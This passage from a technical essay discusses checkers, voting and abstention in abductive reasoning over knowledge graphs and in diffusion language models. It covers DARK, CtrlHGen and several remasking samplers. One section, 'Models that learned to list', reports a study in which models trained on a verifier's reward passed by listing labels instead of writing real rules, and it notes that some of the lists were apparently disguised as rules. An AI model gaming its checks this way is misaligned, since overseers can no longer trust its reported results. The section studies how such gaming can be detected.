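Other kinds of dependence make things worse. If a network has wrongly learned that Finland is a monarchy, it will overrate drafts with that error at every reflection step. Repeated checks then give the wrong token more chances to enter the row instead of catching it. Once it is there, every later draft contains it.

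Checking each step separately can prevent mistakes from building up if the checker is reliable. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies generators whose chance of producing a correct next step is at least α when all the earlier steps are correct. Suppose α is 0.5 and the checker never errs. With twelve tries per step, the chance of finding no correct step is 0.02% at any one step, and the chance of this happening at least once in 64 steps is about 1.6%. DARK lacks this protection because it gives each complete draft a single score.

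Repeated checking and revision can make answers worse if the checker is unreliable. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), language models checked their own answers over several rounds and revised those they rejected. Most of the models judged 60% to 80% of answers correctly, but revision usually spoiled more correct answers than it fixed incorrect ones.

### Separate scores for a correct step and a promising one

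Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, designed a method for cases where neither the generator nor the checker is reliable. It works with ordinary language models that solve problems in written steps, and it uses two scores:

- *V* estimates the chance that the latest step is correct, given that the earlier ones are.
- *Q* estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer if the generator continues from here.

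*V* and *Q* can differ a lot. A step that merely restates the problem is correct but makes no progress, so it might have *V* = 0.98 and *Q* = 0.30. A useful but riskier step might have *V* = 0.90 and *Q* = 0.80. A checker that uses only *V* ranks the restatement higher, while one that uses the product *VQ* ranks the useful step higher, at 0.72 versus 0.29.

The generator proposes each step, and the method accepts it with probability $(VQ)^{\alpha}$, where α sets how much the scores matter. With α = 5, the useful step has a 19% chance of acceptance and the restatement has a 0.2% chance. After a rejection, the generator proposes another step. After five rejections in a row, the method picks one of the five at random, favoring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently and takes a majority vote on the final answer.

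The main experiment used a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and a checker with 7 billion. To train *Q*, Fadeeva and colleagues continued each partial solution ten times and recorded how many continuations reached the right answer. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 47.9 | 587 |
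| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2 | 14,778 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by the checker | 59.4 | 14,791 |
| Beam search on *V* | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| Beam search on *Q* | 58.7 | 12,337 |
| Beam search on *Q*, then a vote | 60.7 | 12,639 |
| Verifier-guided, α = 1 | 59.5 | 10,138 |
| Verifier-guided, α = 10 | 63.1 | 15,179 |

Always keeping the steps with the best *V* used 34 times as many tokens as writing a single solution and was slightly less accurate. Random acceptance with both scores did best, but it beat the closest competitor by only 2.4 points and used about a third more computation. It was ahead of that competitor at α = 5, 10 and 20 but behind at α = 1.

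How the method uses the scores seems to matter at least as much as which scores it has. At α = 10, the method reached 61.8% with *V* alone, 62.4% with *Q* alone and 63.1% with both. In beam search without a vote, the combination reached only 53.6%, compared with 58.7% for *Q* alone.

Fadeeva and colleagues also added random errors to the scores and tested the effect on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. Accuracy generally fell, but the drop was fairly small for the verifier-guided method and much larger for beam search on the science questions. The samples are small, and random noise is a mild test because it doesn't reproduce mistakes that the generator and checker share.

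DARK completes the row once and rates the result, so its score is closer to *Q* than to *V*. It does not separately estimate whether a particular token is sound. In the earlier example with six people, such an estimate could have been higher for "Welsh" than for "the hospital", although both came from the same winning draft.

### Voting, abstaining and better scores

Voting makes a system less dependent on any one score. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) chose answers to competition mathematics problems by a vote among solutions, with weights set by a checker. With eight or more solutions, this beat both a plain majority vote and picking the solution with the top score. But voting can't remove an error that most of the solutions or models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the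 best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

The same applies to repeated checks of a single answer. Iyengar shows that a majority vote among checkers lowers the ceiling exactly when it raises *f* by a larger factor than *t*. In a test with eight language models as judges, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of the eight, and using nine checks instead of one had no clear benefit. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors were less alike, nine checks raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

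Voting is also awkward for abduction, because several different queries can be right. Ten runs of DARK might produce ten different correct queries with one vote each. Grouping the queries by their predicted answers would fix this, but it would bring back the checker's mistakes.

A system can also abstain, returning nothing when no candidate looks good enough. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). For a penalty of four points, that threshold is 80%, so a system whose checker has a 50% ceiling should never answer. Abstaining can lower the score when wrong answers carry no penalty. On a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar found that rejecting low-scoring solutions after a single attempt cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker also rejected good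 repairs. DARK always returns a query, however low its score.

To abstain sensibly, a system needs calibrated scores, meaning that answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Calibration has to be repeated when the generator changes. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models with a fixed pass mark, and 16 of them passed more wrong answers from a stronger generator than from a weaker one. When Iyengar adjusted the pass mark for each generator, only nine did, which is what chance would produce. But calibrating by rescaling all the scores in the same way doesn't change their order, so it can't improve DARK's choice among four drafts.

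Other remedies change which candidate is chosen. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers, on the grounds that a checker is least reliable on material unlike its training data. With this change, accuracy on school mathematics problems kept rising as the number of candidates grew, instead of rising and then falling. Khalaf and colleagues keep the original scores but choose the winner at random, giving higher-scoring candidates better odds. They use a sample of true scores to decide how strongly to favour the highest-scoring candidates.

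Training can improve the checker. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and also better at judging other models' solutions. DARK's developers could try something similar with little extra work. They could collect the network's own drafts, including the nonsensical ones, find each draft's true answers by exact search on the training graph, and train the network to predict those answers. This would target the mistakes the checker makes on the drafts it has to judge, although it could not supply facts missing from the training graph.

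## Why a matching explanation can still be wrong

Suppose the checker never makes a mistake, so a hypothesis that scores 1 really does return the observed entities and no others. It usually has rivals that score 1 as well. *Controllable Logical Hypothesis Generation for Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* reports an average of 50 reasonable hypotheses per observation on DBpedia50, a fairly small graph with 24,624 entities and 351 relations. In one of its examples, the observation is four songs, including "Alibis" and "If the Good Die Young". CtrlHGen wrote three hypotheses that return exactly these four:

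- songs by Tracy Lawrence
- songs by an artist associated with the singer Ken Mellons
- songs by a band associated with both Ken Mellons and Josh Logan

Most people would call the first an explanation and the other two roundabout ways of pointing to the same musician. If the graph gains a second artist associated with Mellons, the second description will return that artist's songs too, while the first will still return only Lawrence's. But the Jaccard score does not distinguish between the three. In HypoAgent's evaluation, Gao and colleagues also give full marks to any query with the right answers.

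In a less convincing example, the observation is 14 organizations, including Intel, Walmart, Pixar and the Los Angeles Kings. "Employers of people who worked on the crew of *Smokin' Aces*" scores 1, and so does the same description with a different film, *The Phantom*. The paper presents these as hidden associations, but I suspect a more mundane explanation is enough. The relation's name, "film crew role", suggests that it links films to jobs. If so, any film that lists the right job would match.

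Bayes' rule gives a way to measure what a match is worth. For two hypotheses and an observation *O*,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid O)}{P(H_2 \mid O)} = \frac{P(O \mid H_1)}{P(O \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If both hypotheses imply *O*, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the observation doesn't change the odds between them. It does count against hypotheses that don't match. Suppose there are 10,000 equally plausible hypotheses, exactly one is right, and 50 match, including the right one. A match then raises a hypothesis's chance of being right 200-fold, from 0.01% to 2%, but the hypothesis still has a 98% chance of being wrong.

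### From Peirce to inference to the best explanation

In the schema of Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher who coined the term "abduction", someone observes a surprising fact *C*, notices that *C* would be a matter of course if *A* were true, and concludes only that there is reason to suspect *A*. They then use deduction to derive testable consequences of *A*, and induction to judge *A* by the results of those tests.

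Igor Douven discusses two of Harry Frankfurt's objections to this schema in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. The first is that the schema was supposed to describe how new ideas arise, but *A* already appears in a premise, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. In DARK, the generator comes up with the hypothesis. The second is that infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same fact, so accounting for it is hardly enough to single one out for testing. Douven replies that infinitely many hypotheses might imply a fact while only a handful explain it satisfactorily. DARK's score doesn't capture this difference because it measures only what a query implies.

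Later philosophers used "abduction" for a bolder inference, or "inference to the best explanation". In the textbook version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), we start with some evidence and a set of candidate explanations, and infer that the best one is *true*. Its best-known success is the discovery of Neptune. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently proposed an unseen planet as the cause, and astronomers soon found it. In 1859, Le Verrier explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist. The right explanation was general relativity, which nobody could have included among the candidates at the time.

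### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen turned this kind of failure into a general objection to the textbook rule. The rule compares only the explanations that someone has thought of, so it is reliable only if the right one is usually among them. Otherwise it picks "the best of a bad lot". There is no obvious reason to expect people to usually think of the right explanation, and even less reason to expect four random drafts from a ten-layer network to include it.

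Peter Lipton suggested adding the hypothesis "none of the above" to the list, so that something on it must be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how to rank this hypothesis as an explanation because it makes no definite predictions. The same problem arises with a knowledge graph, where "some query other than these four" has no set of answers and therefore no Jaccard score.

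Lipton and Alan Musgrave also proposed accepting the best explanation only if it is good enough. HypoAgent has a rule of this kind, since it stops revising when a query's score passes a threshold. The threshold helps when every candidate matches poorly. It can't distinguish between the fifty that match perfectly, and philosophers have no agreed standard for "good enough" that would do so.

Theo Kuipers instead draws a weaker conclusion: if one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, he infers only that it is closer to the truth than they are. This suits DARK's intermediate steps, which need only a better starting point, but a user who receives the finished query will probably want more. In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey argues that the bad-lot objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of inference to the best explanation, and offers a version that survives it.

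Some defenders argue that each success, such as the discovery of Neptune, adds a little support for the method. This argument is more useful for software than for astronomy, because a developer can run a generator on thousands of observations and count how often its winning hypotheses agree with facts it was not given. The count would apply only to observations like those in the test.

### Listing the observed entities

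A hypothesis can match perfectly without explaining anything. For Denmark, Norway and Sweden, the hypothesis "*x* is Denmark, or *x* is Norway, or *x* is Sweden" scores 1, but it gives no reason why the three belong together and no information about any other country.

DARK's 13 query patterns mostly rule out explanations that only list the observed entities. None of them allows a condition like "*x* is Denmark", because every condition must use a relation. Only two patterns contain "or", and each joins two branches, while an observation can have up to 32 entities.

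A query can still just list the entities in a small observation. For example, "country whose capital is Oslo, or country whose capital is Stockholm" is a legal query, but it only lists Norway and Sweden. With more entities, one branch can state a real rule while the other adds an entity the rule misses. Similarly, "not" can exclude an entity the rule wrongly covers.

A matching query is more likely to be a coincidence when the group is small. On DBpedia50, a condition made of one relation and one entity can take about 8.6 million forms, so the 13 patterns allow roughly 4 × 10²⁰ queries. There are only about 2.5 × 10¹² possible groups of three entities, so although most queries return nothing, an arbitrary group of three could easily have a matching query by luck. Of the possible groups of ten, fewer than one in 10¹⁶ can have an exact match. A query that matches ten entities therefore reflects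 some real structure in the group, though it may be the wrong structure, as the film crew example suggests.

An explanation can also include the entities it is meant to explain. For the 14 organizations, CtrlHGen produced "employers of people who have worked for Avid Technology but never for Yahoo", which scores 1. Avid is one of the 14, so the query explains the group by its similarity to one of its own members. Some general-purpose language models repeated every observation. Given fever, fatigue and headache, they answered with a query that amounts to "symptoms of fever, headache and fatigue".

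### A true rule that loses to a false one

Missing facts can make a wrong explanation fit the records better than the right one. Suppose four patients, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, have the same rash, caused by a drug that all four take. All four also stayed on ward 3, as did Eve, who has no rash. If the hospital never recorded Dev's prescription or Eve's stay, then in its records ward 3 matches the rash exactly, while the drug accounts for only three of the four cases.

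| Explanation | Patients in the records | Score | Patients in fact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug | Ana, Ben, Cleo | 0.75 | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev | 1 |
| Stayed on ward 3 | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev | 1 | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev, Eve | 0.80 |

An exact search of the records ranks the ward above the true cause because a single prescription is missing. Adding Eve's stay would not change this, because the ward would still lead by 0.80 to 0.75.

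Missing facts affect rules with several conditions most, because each condition needs its own fact about each entity. The more conditions a true rule has, the more likely it is that a wrong rule will score higher. In DARK's experiments, the training graph lacks 20% of the facts. If facts go missing at random, a true rule for four entities still returns all of them 41% of the time when it has one condition, 17% when it has two, and 7% when it has three.

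HypoAgent's experiments offer some indirect evidence. One of Gao and colleagues' baselines searches the training graph for the hypothesis that best fits the observation. When tested on the full graph, which restores the hidden facts, its choices scored only 0.42 for BioKG, 0.50 for PharmKG8k (another biomedical graph) and 0.46 for DBpedia50, although a hypothesis with a score of 1 existed in every case. Missing facts in the training graph are one likely reason, but the search may also have overlooked good hypotheses. HypoAgent ranks its candidates on the same incomplete graph and did far better, so the training-graph score is still a useful guide when the candidates are good.

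### What could break the tie

The obvious extra criterion is simplicity, which favors "songs by Tracy Lawrence" over the two descriptions that go through other singers. It would also keep out conditions that don't change the results. In another CtrlHGen example, "parent genres of hard bop" returns blues, jazz, rhythm and blues, and bebop, and a longer query that also mentions two jazz musicians returns the same four genres.

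The score alone doesn't favor simple queries. When CtrlHGen was free to choose the number of relations, it tended to write queries with many relations and seldom wrote one with a single relation. The training data may be the cause, because before augmentation they contain equal numbers of queries from each of 13 patterns, and eight of those patterns have three relations while only one has a single relation.

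Simplicity can mislead, though. In the hospital example, the drug and the ward are equally simple explanations. Whether something counts as one condition also depends on which relations the graph happens to include. And people seem to rely on simplicity too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which participants grossly overrated the probability of simple explanations.

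In the hospital case, a doctor would investigate the drug first despite its lower score, because drugs often cause rashes and wards seldom do. In Bayesian terms, the doctor starts with a higher prior probability, P(*H*), for the drug. Lipton argued that explanatory considerations should help set these priors, but probability theory does not determine them, and two reasonable people can start from different values.

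A trained generator already has something like a prior, because it proposes some queries more often than others. This seems to help a lot. A single unchecked query from CtrlHGen averaged between 0.63 and 0.78 on the same three graphs where the direct search scored between 0.42 and 0.50. The comparison favors CtrlHGen, however, because it received hints about the target query that the search could not use. Its prior also reflects how often the benchmark's sampler produces each kind of query, which may have little to do with how often that kind of query is the real explanation.

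A more direct test is to hide part of the observation. The system could hide Sweden, look for a hypothesis that fits Denmark and Norway, and then check whether that hypothesis returns Sweden. The list "Denmark or Norway" fails, and the description "Nordic Council member state, and monarchy" passes. The usual score would have to ignore Sweden until the test, because otherwise the list scores 1 and the Nordic description scores only 2/3 for including an extra country. This approach requires enough entities in the observation to hide one. It also would not rule out the ward as an explanation, because the records show it for all four patients.

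### Letting the user decide

The conditions that a user gives CtrlHGen, such as the number of entities or relations in the query, also narrow the set of possible explanations. The paper's motivating example is three autoimmune diseases: lupus, antiphospholipid syndrome and Sjögren's syndrome. A pathologist may want to know that they are chronic and produce autoantibodies, while a doctor choosing a treatment may care more that hydroxychloroquine treats them. Both explanations can be true, and the condition selects the one that is useful to the user.

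During its reinforcement learning stage, CtrlHGen earns this reward for a hypothesis *H* under a condition *C*:

$$R = 0.5\left(J + 0.5\,D + 0.5\,V\right) + 0.5\,R_{\text{cond}}$$

*J* is the Jaccard score and *V* is the overlap coefficient. *D* is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared entities divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. $R_{\text{cond}}$ is 1 if *H* meets the condition and 0 otherwise. A query that matches perfectly but fails the user's condition scores 1.0. A query that meets the condition and returns three of the four observed entities and no others scores 1.34, so training favors it even though it is less accurate.

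On WN18RR, with the pattern as the condition, dropping $R_{\text{cond}}$ raised the Jaccard score slightly, from 77.0 to 77.5 on a 100-point scale, but lowered the share of queries that met the condition from 93.5% to 68.3%.

The test is easier than real use because the conditions come from the reference query. A simulated user who demands an entity always names one that appears in a correct explanation. A real user may ask for something irrelevant, and CtrlHGen can then include it without using it to explain anything. When asked to include the BAFTA Award for Best Sound in an explanation of the 14 organizations, it wrote "employers of people nominated for that award, or of people who have worked for the Los Angeles Kings". This query scores 1 and meets the condition, even though the award may contribute nothing.

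### Training the generator on the score

The score used to choose among drafts is also the reward in DARK's reinforcement learning stage, where an exact search of the training graph finds each query's answers. Bai and colleagues had already trained AbductiveKGR on the same kind of reward.

DARK's new feature is that the network can write both halves of a pair, the query and the set of entities. Gao and colleagues call this logic exploration. Suppose the row reads "Nordic Council member state, and ___ ___" on the query side and "Norway, ___, ___" on the answer side. The network could fill in "monarchy" and add Denmark and Sweden, or it could fill in "borders Finland", add Sweden and end the list there. Both pairs receive a reward of 1, so the network can train on combinations that were not in its supervised training pairs.

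Starting from a completely blank row would cause two problems. First, nearly every pair would score 0. DARK learns by comparing the pairs in a group, usually by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which pushes the network toward the best pair and away from the worst. If all four rewards are 0, the network has nothing to learn from because no pair is better or worse than the others.

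The other problem is that once the network finds a pair that works, such as "country whose capital is Oslo" and "Norway", it could write that pair every time and get the full reward. To prevent this, DARK starts from a real pair and blanks out only some of its tokens. The remaining tokens differ from case to case, so no single answer fits them all, and they also make a good score easier to reach. Gao and colleagues also mix in ordinary abduction and deduction exercises, and they penalize the network for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

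Training also requires the probability that the network gives to each token it wrote, which a masked diffusion model doesn't provide as directly as a left-to-right model does. DARK estimates these probabilities with an existing method called coupled-GRPO, which makes two copies of the finished row and blanks different tokens in each, so that every generated token is blank in exactly one copy. It averages the resulting estimates with one from a fully blank copy.

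Gao and colleagues compared six versions on DBpedia50, with ten epochs of reinforcement learning for each version that had any:

| Version | What reinforcement learning trained |
|---|---|
| Without RL | Nothing |
| DARK-A | Abduction only |
| DARK-D | Deduction only |
| DARK-M | Abduction and deduction, mixed |
| DARK-E | Logic exploration |
| DARK-RL | Logic exploration and both tasks |

Every kind of reinforcement learning gave better results than using none. Training on one task modestly helped the other, which supports the idea that the two share knowledge. Logic exploration improved both, and the full combination did best. The Jaccard scores came from the test graph, so the gains in abduction did not come only from memorizing the training graph's gaps. But the queries were graded only by their answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether they became better explanations.

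The hospital problem also doesn't show up during training on the benchmark, because DARK's training pairs come from the incomplete graph. If Dev's prescription is missing from the graph, Dev is missing from the observation too, and the drug explanation scores 1. Real observations would include Dev, so the ward explanation would earn the higher reward, and training would make the network more likely to generate explanations like it.

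### Models that learned to list

Language models trained on a checker's reward have learned to list the label of each example instead of finding a general rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound, and the model has to write a logical rule that accounts for the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An ordinary checker runs the rule and compares the results with the labels, so it also accepts a list that only repeats the labels, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound".

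To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues ran each one a second time after renaming every train and car. The rule about red cars still works, because the colors haven't changed. The list fails, because "train 0" no longer exists. The puzzles came in four levels of difficulty with 250 puzzles each, and lists were most common at the hardest level:

| Model | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule | Hard puzzles passed with a list | Lists in all 1,000 puzzles |
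|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano passed the ordinary check on about three-quarters of the hard puzzles, well ahead of GPT-5, but around 96% of those passes were lists rather than real rules. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more real rules but also produced more lists.

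Some of the lists looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote one that makes a train eastbound if it has any one of a series of named cars. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that training encourages models to disguise such lists. The model may equally have been trying to follow the instruction to write a rule.

The comparison between models suggests a cause but doesn't establish it. No model without this kind of training produced a list, but neither did OLMo-3 32B, which had it, and OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5. Helff and colleagues ran a more convincing, controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker's reward and the other with the renaming check. In the first run, the two scores agreed until around step 250. Then the ordinary score kept climbing while the renaming score leveled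 off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

The experiment covers one type of puzzle and one fairly small model, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to abduction. DARK's patterns make plain lists much harder to write than they were in the train puzzles, so I expect less of this behavior from DARK. Its developers could still use the test if they renamed only the observed entities. Renaming every entity would break good queries, since "Nordic Council member state" has to include the Nordic Council. The narrower renaming would catch any query that depends on an observed entity, such as the one about Avid Technology. It would miss "capital is Oslo, or capital is Stockholm", and catching that query would require a held-out country.

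## How a wrong choice can be undone

DARK never changes a token after filling it in, a rule that Gao and colleagues kept from standard masked diffusion. The network uses each fixed token as context at every later step, which helps its predictions if the token is right and harms them if it is wrong.

In the earlier example with six people, the observation is {a, b, c}, and "speaks Welsh and lives in Cardiff" fits it exactly. Suppose a reflection step copied "works at" from its winning draft, so the row reads "speaks ___ and works at ___". The hospital is the only workplace in the graph, so the best query left is "speaks Welsh and works at the hospital", which wrongly includes *d* and scores 3/4. Every later reflection step will rank that query highest, however many candidates it drafts. The error can't be detected from the score, because 3/4 was also the best score before the sampler fixed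 the wrong token.

By the end, the row reads "speaks Welsh and works at the hospital", where "works at" and "the hospital" are both wrong. If only "works at" becomes blank again, the network will almost certainly put it back, because "the hospital" is still next to it. A good repair therefore blanks both wrong tokens together, so that the network can draft "lives in Cardiff", and keeps "Welsh".

### Reopening tokens at random

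The simplest remedy is to let filled tokens become blank again by chance. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, built a sampler called ReMDM that reopens each filled token with a small probability $\sigma_t$ at each step. By itself, this would leave the row emptier than the masking schedule intends, so ReMDM also raises the chance of filling each blank to

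$$\frac{\alpha_s-(1-\sigma_t)\,\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}$$

At each step, ReMDM masks each filled token again with probability $\sigma_t$, and it raises the chance of filling each masked token to compensate. Halfway through 64 steps of the linear schedule, $\sigma_t$ = 0.02 raises this chance from 3.1% to 5.1%. The average number of filled tokens at each step is then the same as it would be without remasking. The network's inputs are therefore about as full as those in its training, so ReMDM works with an existing model without retraining.

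A reopened token usually stays blank for a while, which gives its neighbour time to reopen too. At the halfway rates, if "works at" reopens, there is about a one in four chance that "the hospital" also reopens before the sampler refills "works at". If it doesn't, the network will probably restore the mistake.

One version of ReMDM stores the probability that the network gave each token when filling it in, and reopens low-probability tokens more often. The preference is mild. A token filled in at a probability of 0.3 is about 1.8 times as likely to reopen as one filled in at 0.9, and the ratio can never exceed about 2.7. The stored probability doesn't change until the token reopens, so "works at" keeps its original probability even if later tokens make it look wrong.

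For long texts, Wang and colleagues delayed remasking until there was enough context to correct mistakes. The sampler fills 90% of the positions without remasking, then spends half its steps remasking and refilling tokens, and finally fills the remaining blanks. With 1,024 steps and $\sigma_t$ = 0.02, it remasks each position about nine times on average.

ReMDM greatly improved the text. On MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing on which real text scores 1, ordinary sampling scored 0.042 with 1,024 steps and 0.035 with 4,096. ReMDM scored 0.403 and 0.656 respectively, and a left-to-right model with the same architecture scored 0.760. The gain was much smaller on problems that have a right answer. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, ReMDM raised the accuracy of LLaDA from 45.2% to 46.1%.

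The difference makes sense because ReMDM never tests an answer. It gives the network more chances to generate text to which the network assigns a high probability, and it can favor such text too strongly. Wang and colleagues found that some settings produced text so repetitive that another model rated it as extremely predictable, with "love love love" as the extreme case. In DARK, random remasking would help only where the network already associates the observation with the right query.

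### Training the model to find its mistakes

*Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models* describes training the network to choose which tokens to reopen. The blank becomes one of the tokens the network can predict. The sampler reopens a filled position if a blank is more probable there than the current token, for example if "works at" has a probability of 0.3 and a blank has 0.5. It fills each blank with the most probable token.

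The procedure plants mistakes in the training rows. It takes a correct sequence, blanks some tokens and replaces others with wrong ones, which can come from the model's own most likely wrong guesses. The network learns to predict a blank for each wrong token, the original token for each blank, and no change for each correct token. DARK's supervised training does not include this task.

Because the rule involves no randomness, a row that comes up twice leads to the same next row both times. The sampler could blank "works at", restore it and blank it again forever. To prevent this, the method adds a trace of earlier tokens to the network's input at each position:

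$$h_i(t)=u_i(t)+\gamma\,\rho\,h_i(t-1)$$

Here $u_i(t)$ is the list of numbers that represents the token at position *i* in step *t*, and $h_i(t)$ is the list that the network receives. The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and can make older tokens count for less. At each step, $\rho$ rotates the previous list by a fixed amount. A token's total rotation therefore depends on its age, which lets the network distinguish the current token from past ones. The trace adds no trainable parameters.

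In a Sudoku test of the trace, a very small network (0.81 million parameters) received solved boards in which 4 to 20 digits had been replaced with wrong ones, and had to find and correct them. It restored 82.4% of the boards exactly without the trace and 93.4% with it. The trace also reduced the share of reopened errors that the network later filled with the same wrong digit, from 0.57% to 0.03%. Such repeats were rare even without the trace, so it probably also helps in other ways, for example by showing which digits the network has tried.

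In one mathematics problem, LLaDA had to find *a* + *b*, where *a* < *x* < *b* is the solution of −4 < 2(*x* − 1) < 8. It first wrote −2 + 4 = 2 and gave 2 as its answer. It later blanked the −2 and the 4, replaced them with −1 and 5, and corrected the sum to 4. It changed the final answer to 4 only after making these corrections.

On two benchmarks, LLaDA with reflective masking did better than LLaDA with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.8% on MATH-500, a gain of 12 problems, and from 30.6% to 39.4% on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. The same training also raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 81.3% to 86.1%, although that test used ordinary multiple-choice scoring without any revision. Some of the gain on the other two benchmarks could therefore come from a better-trained network rather than from revision. Running the trained model with reopening switched off would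 show how much.

DARK's developers could easily make suitable training rows by swapping a relation or an entity in a correct query. With the observation in the row, the network could learn that "works at" doesn't belong in the query. It would still miss mistakes that come from errors in what it has learned.

### Redoing part of a finished answer

A sampler can also finish an answer and then redo parts of it. *Inference-Time Scaling in Diffusion Models through Iterative Partial Refinement* (Kang, Yoon and Ahn, 2026) does this without a checker. In each round, the method replaces a random quarter of the answer with noise and regenerates that quarter while holding the rest fixed.

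They tested it on Sudoku grids made of images of handwritten digits, with at most 26 of the 81 cells given. The table shows how many grids obeyed the rules after 50 rounds:

| What each round redoes | Valid grids |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first answer only) | 55.8% |
| A random 10% | 72.6% |
| A random 25% | 75.0% |
| A random 50% | 54.2% |
| The same 25% every time | 57.0% |

The model has little context when it fills the first cells, but it has most of a grid to work from when it redoes one. Redoing half of the grid removes too much of that context, and redoing the same quarter each time leaves mistakes elsewhere uncorrected.

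The gain required about 13 times as much computation as a single pass. The extra denoising steps are unlikely to be the main reason for it. The method used ten steps for each redone cell and only three in the first pass, but redoing half the grid with the same ten steps did slightly worse than the first answer.

This kind of refinement can correct mistakes that come from generating cells too early, but not mistakes in what the network has learned. If the first answer were already a perfect random draw from the network's distribution, redrawing part of it given the rest would produce another draw from the same distribution, no better on average.

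Choosing tokens at random would be a slow way to repair the Welsh query. The query has five tokens if "works at" and "the hospital" count as one each, so redoing two at random picks the right pair one time in ten. The other nine pairs leave at least one wrong token in place, and some include "Welsh", which could then be replaced. Without a checker, the method also can't detect a perfect query and stop.

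Lee, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Cyclic Diffusion Search*, add a checker. Their method works on continuous data, to which it can add any amount of noise, and goes through the following cycle:

1. Generate several complete answers quickly, with few denoising steps.
2. Score them and keep the best.
3. Copy each survivor several times and add a different amount of noise to each copy.
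4. Remove the noise to get new complete answers, and return to line 2.

The search ends when all the survivors come from the lightest noise level for several cycles in a row, which suggests that larger changes have stopped helping. PRISM, the method for diffusion language models described earlier, similarly turns parts of its surviving drafts back into blanks.

The different noise levels matter because small and large mistakes need different repairs. In a toy problem, the method had to reach a target among clusters of points. With only light noise, it succeeded 95% of the time when the clusters were close together and 26% when they were far apart. With the next heavier level instead, it succeeded 0% of the time when they were close together and 59% when they were far apart. With all the levels together, it succeeded every time in both cases. On Sudoku, the surviving candidates tended to come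 from heavy noise in early cycles and light noise in later ones.

The method reached 100% accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 95.5% for Search over Paths, an earlier method that also adds noise back. However, the checker scored each grid by the share of entries that matched the correct solution. A real solver doesn't have that solution, so the result shows only how well the search works when the checker has it. Counting broken Sudoku rules would have been a fairer check. DARK's score doesn't have this problem, because it never uses the reference query.

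### Stepping back when the checker is unreliable

These methods leave open whether undoing choices helps when the checker is wrong. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that it can, for models that write from left to right. Their checker estimates the value of an unfinished text, which is the average reward of its possible completions.

Take a model that writes strings of the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and suppose that c is forbidden. On average, half the letters in the allowed strings are a. Suppose also that the checker overrates every unfinished string ending in a by 10%. A sampler that only moves forward will then choose a 52.4% of the time. In 100 letters, this adds two or three extra a's, which is well within normal variation. In 10,000 letters, it produces about 5,238 a's, while correct sampling would produce 5,000, plus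 or minus about 50. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in examples like this, the distance from the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it nears its maximum, where $\varepsilon$ is the checker's relative error and $H$ is the length of the string.

Their algorithm, VGB, can also delete the last token. If $\hat V$ is the checker's estimate and $\pi$ is the model's probability, each possible move from a text *x* has the following weight:

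| Move | Weight |
|---|---|
| Add token *y* | $\pi(y \mid x)\,\hat V(xy)$ |
| Delete the last token | $\hat V(x)$ |

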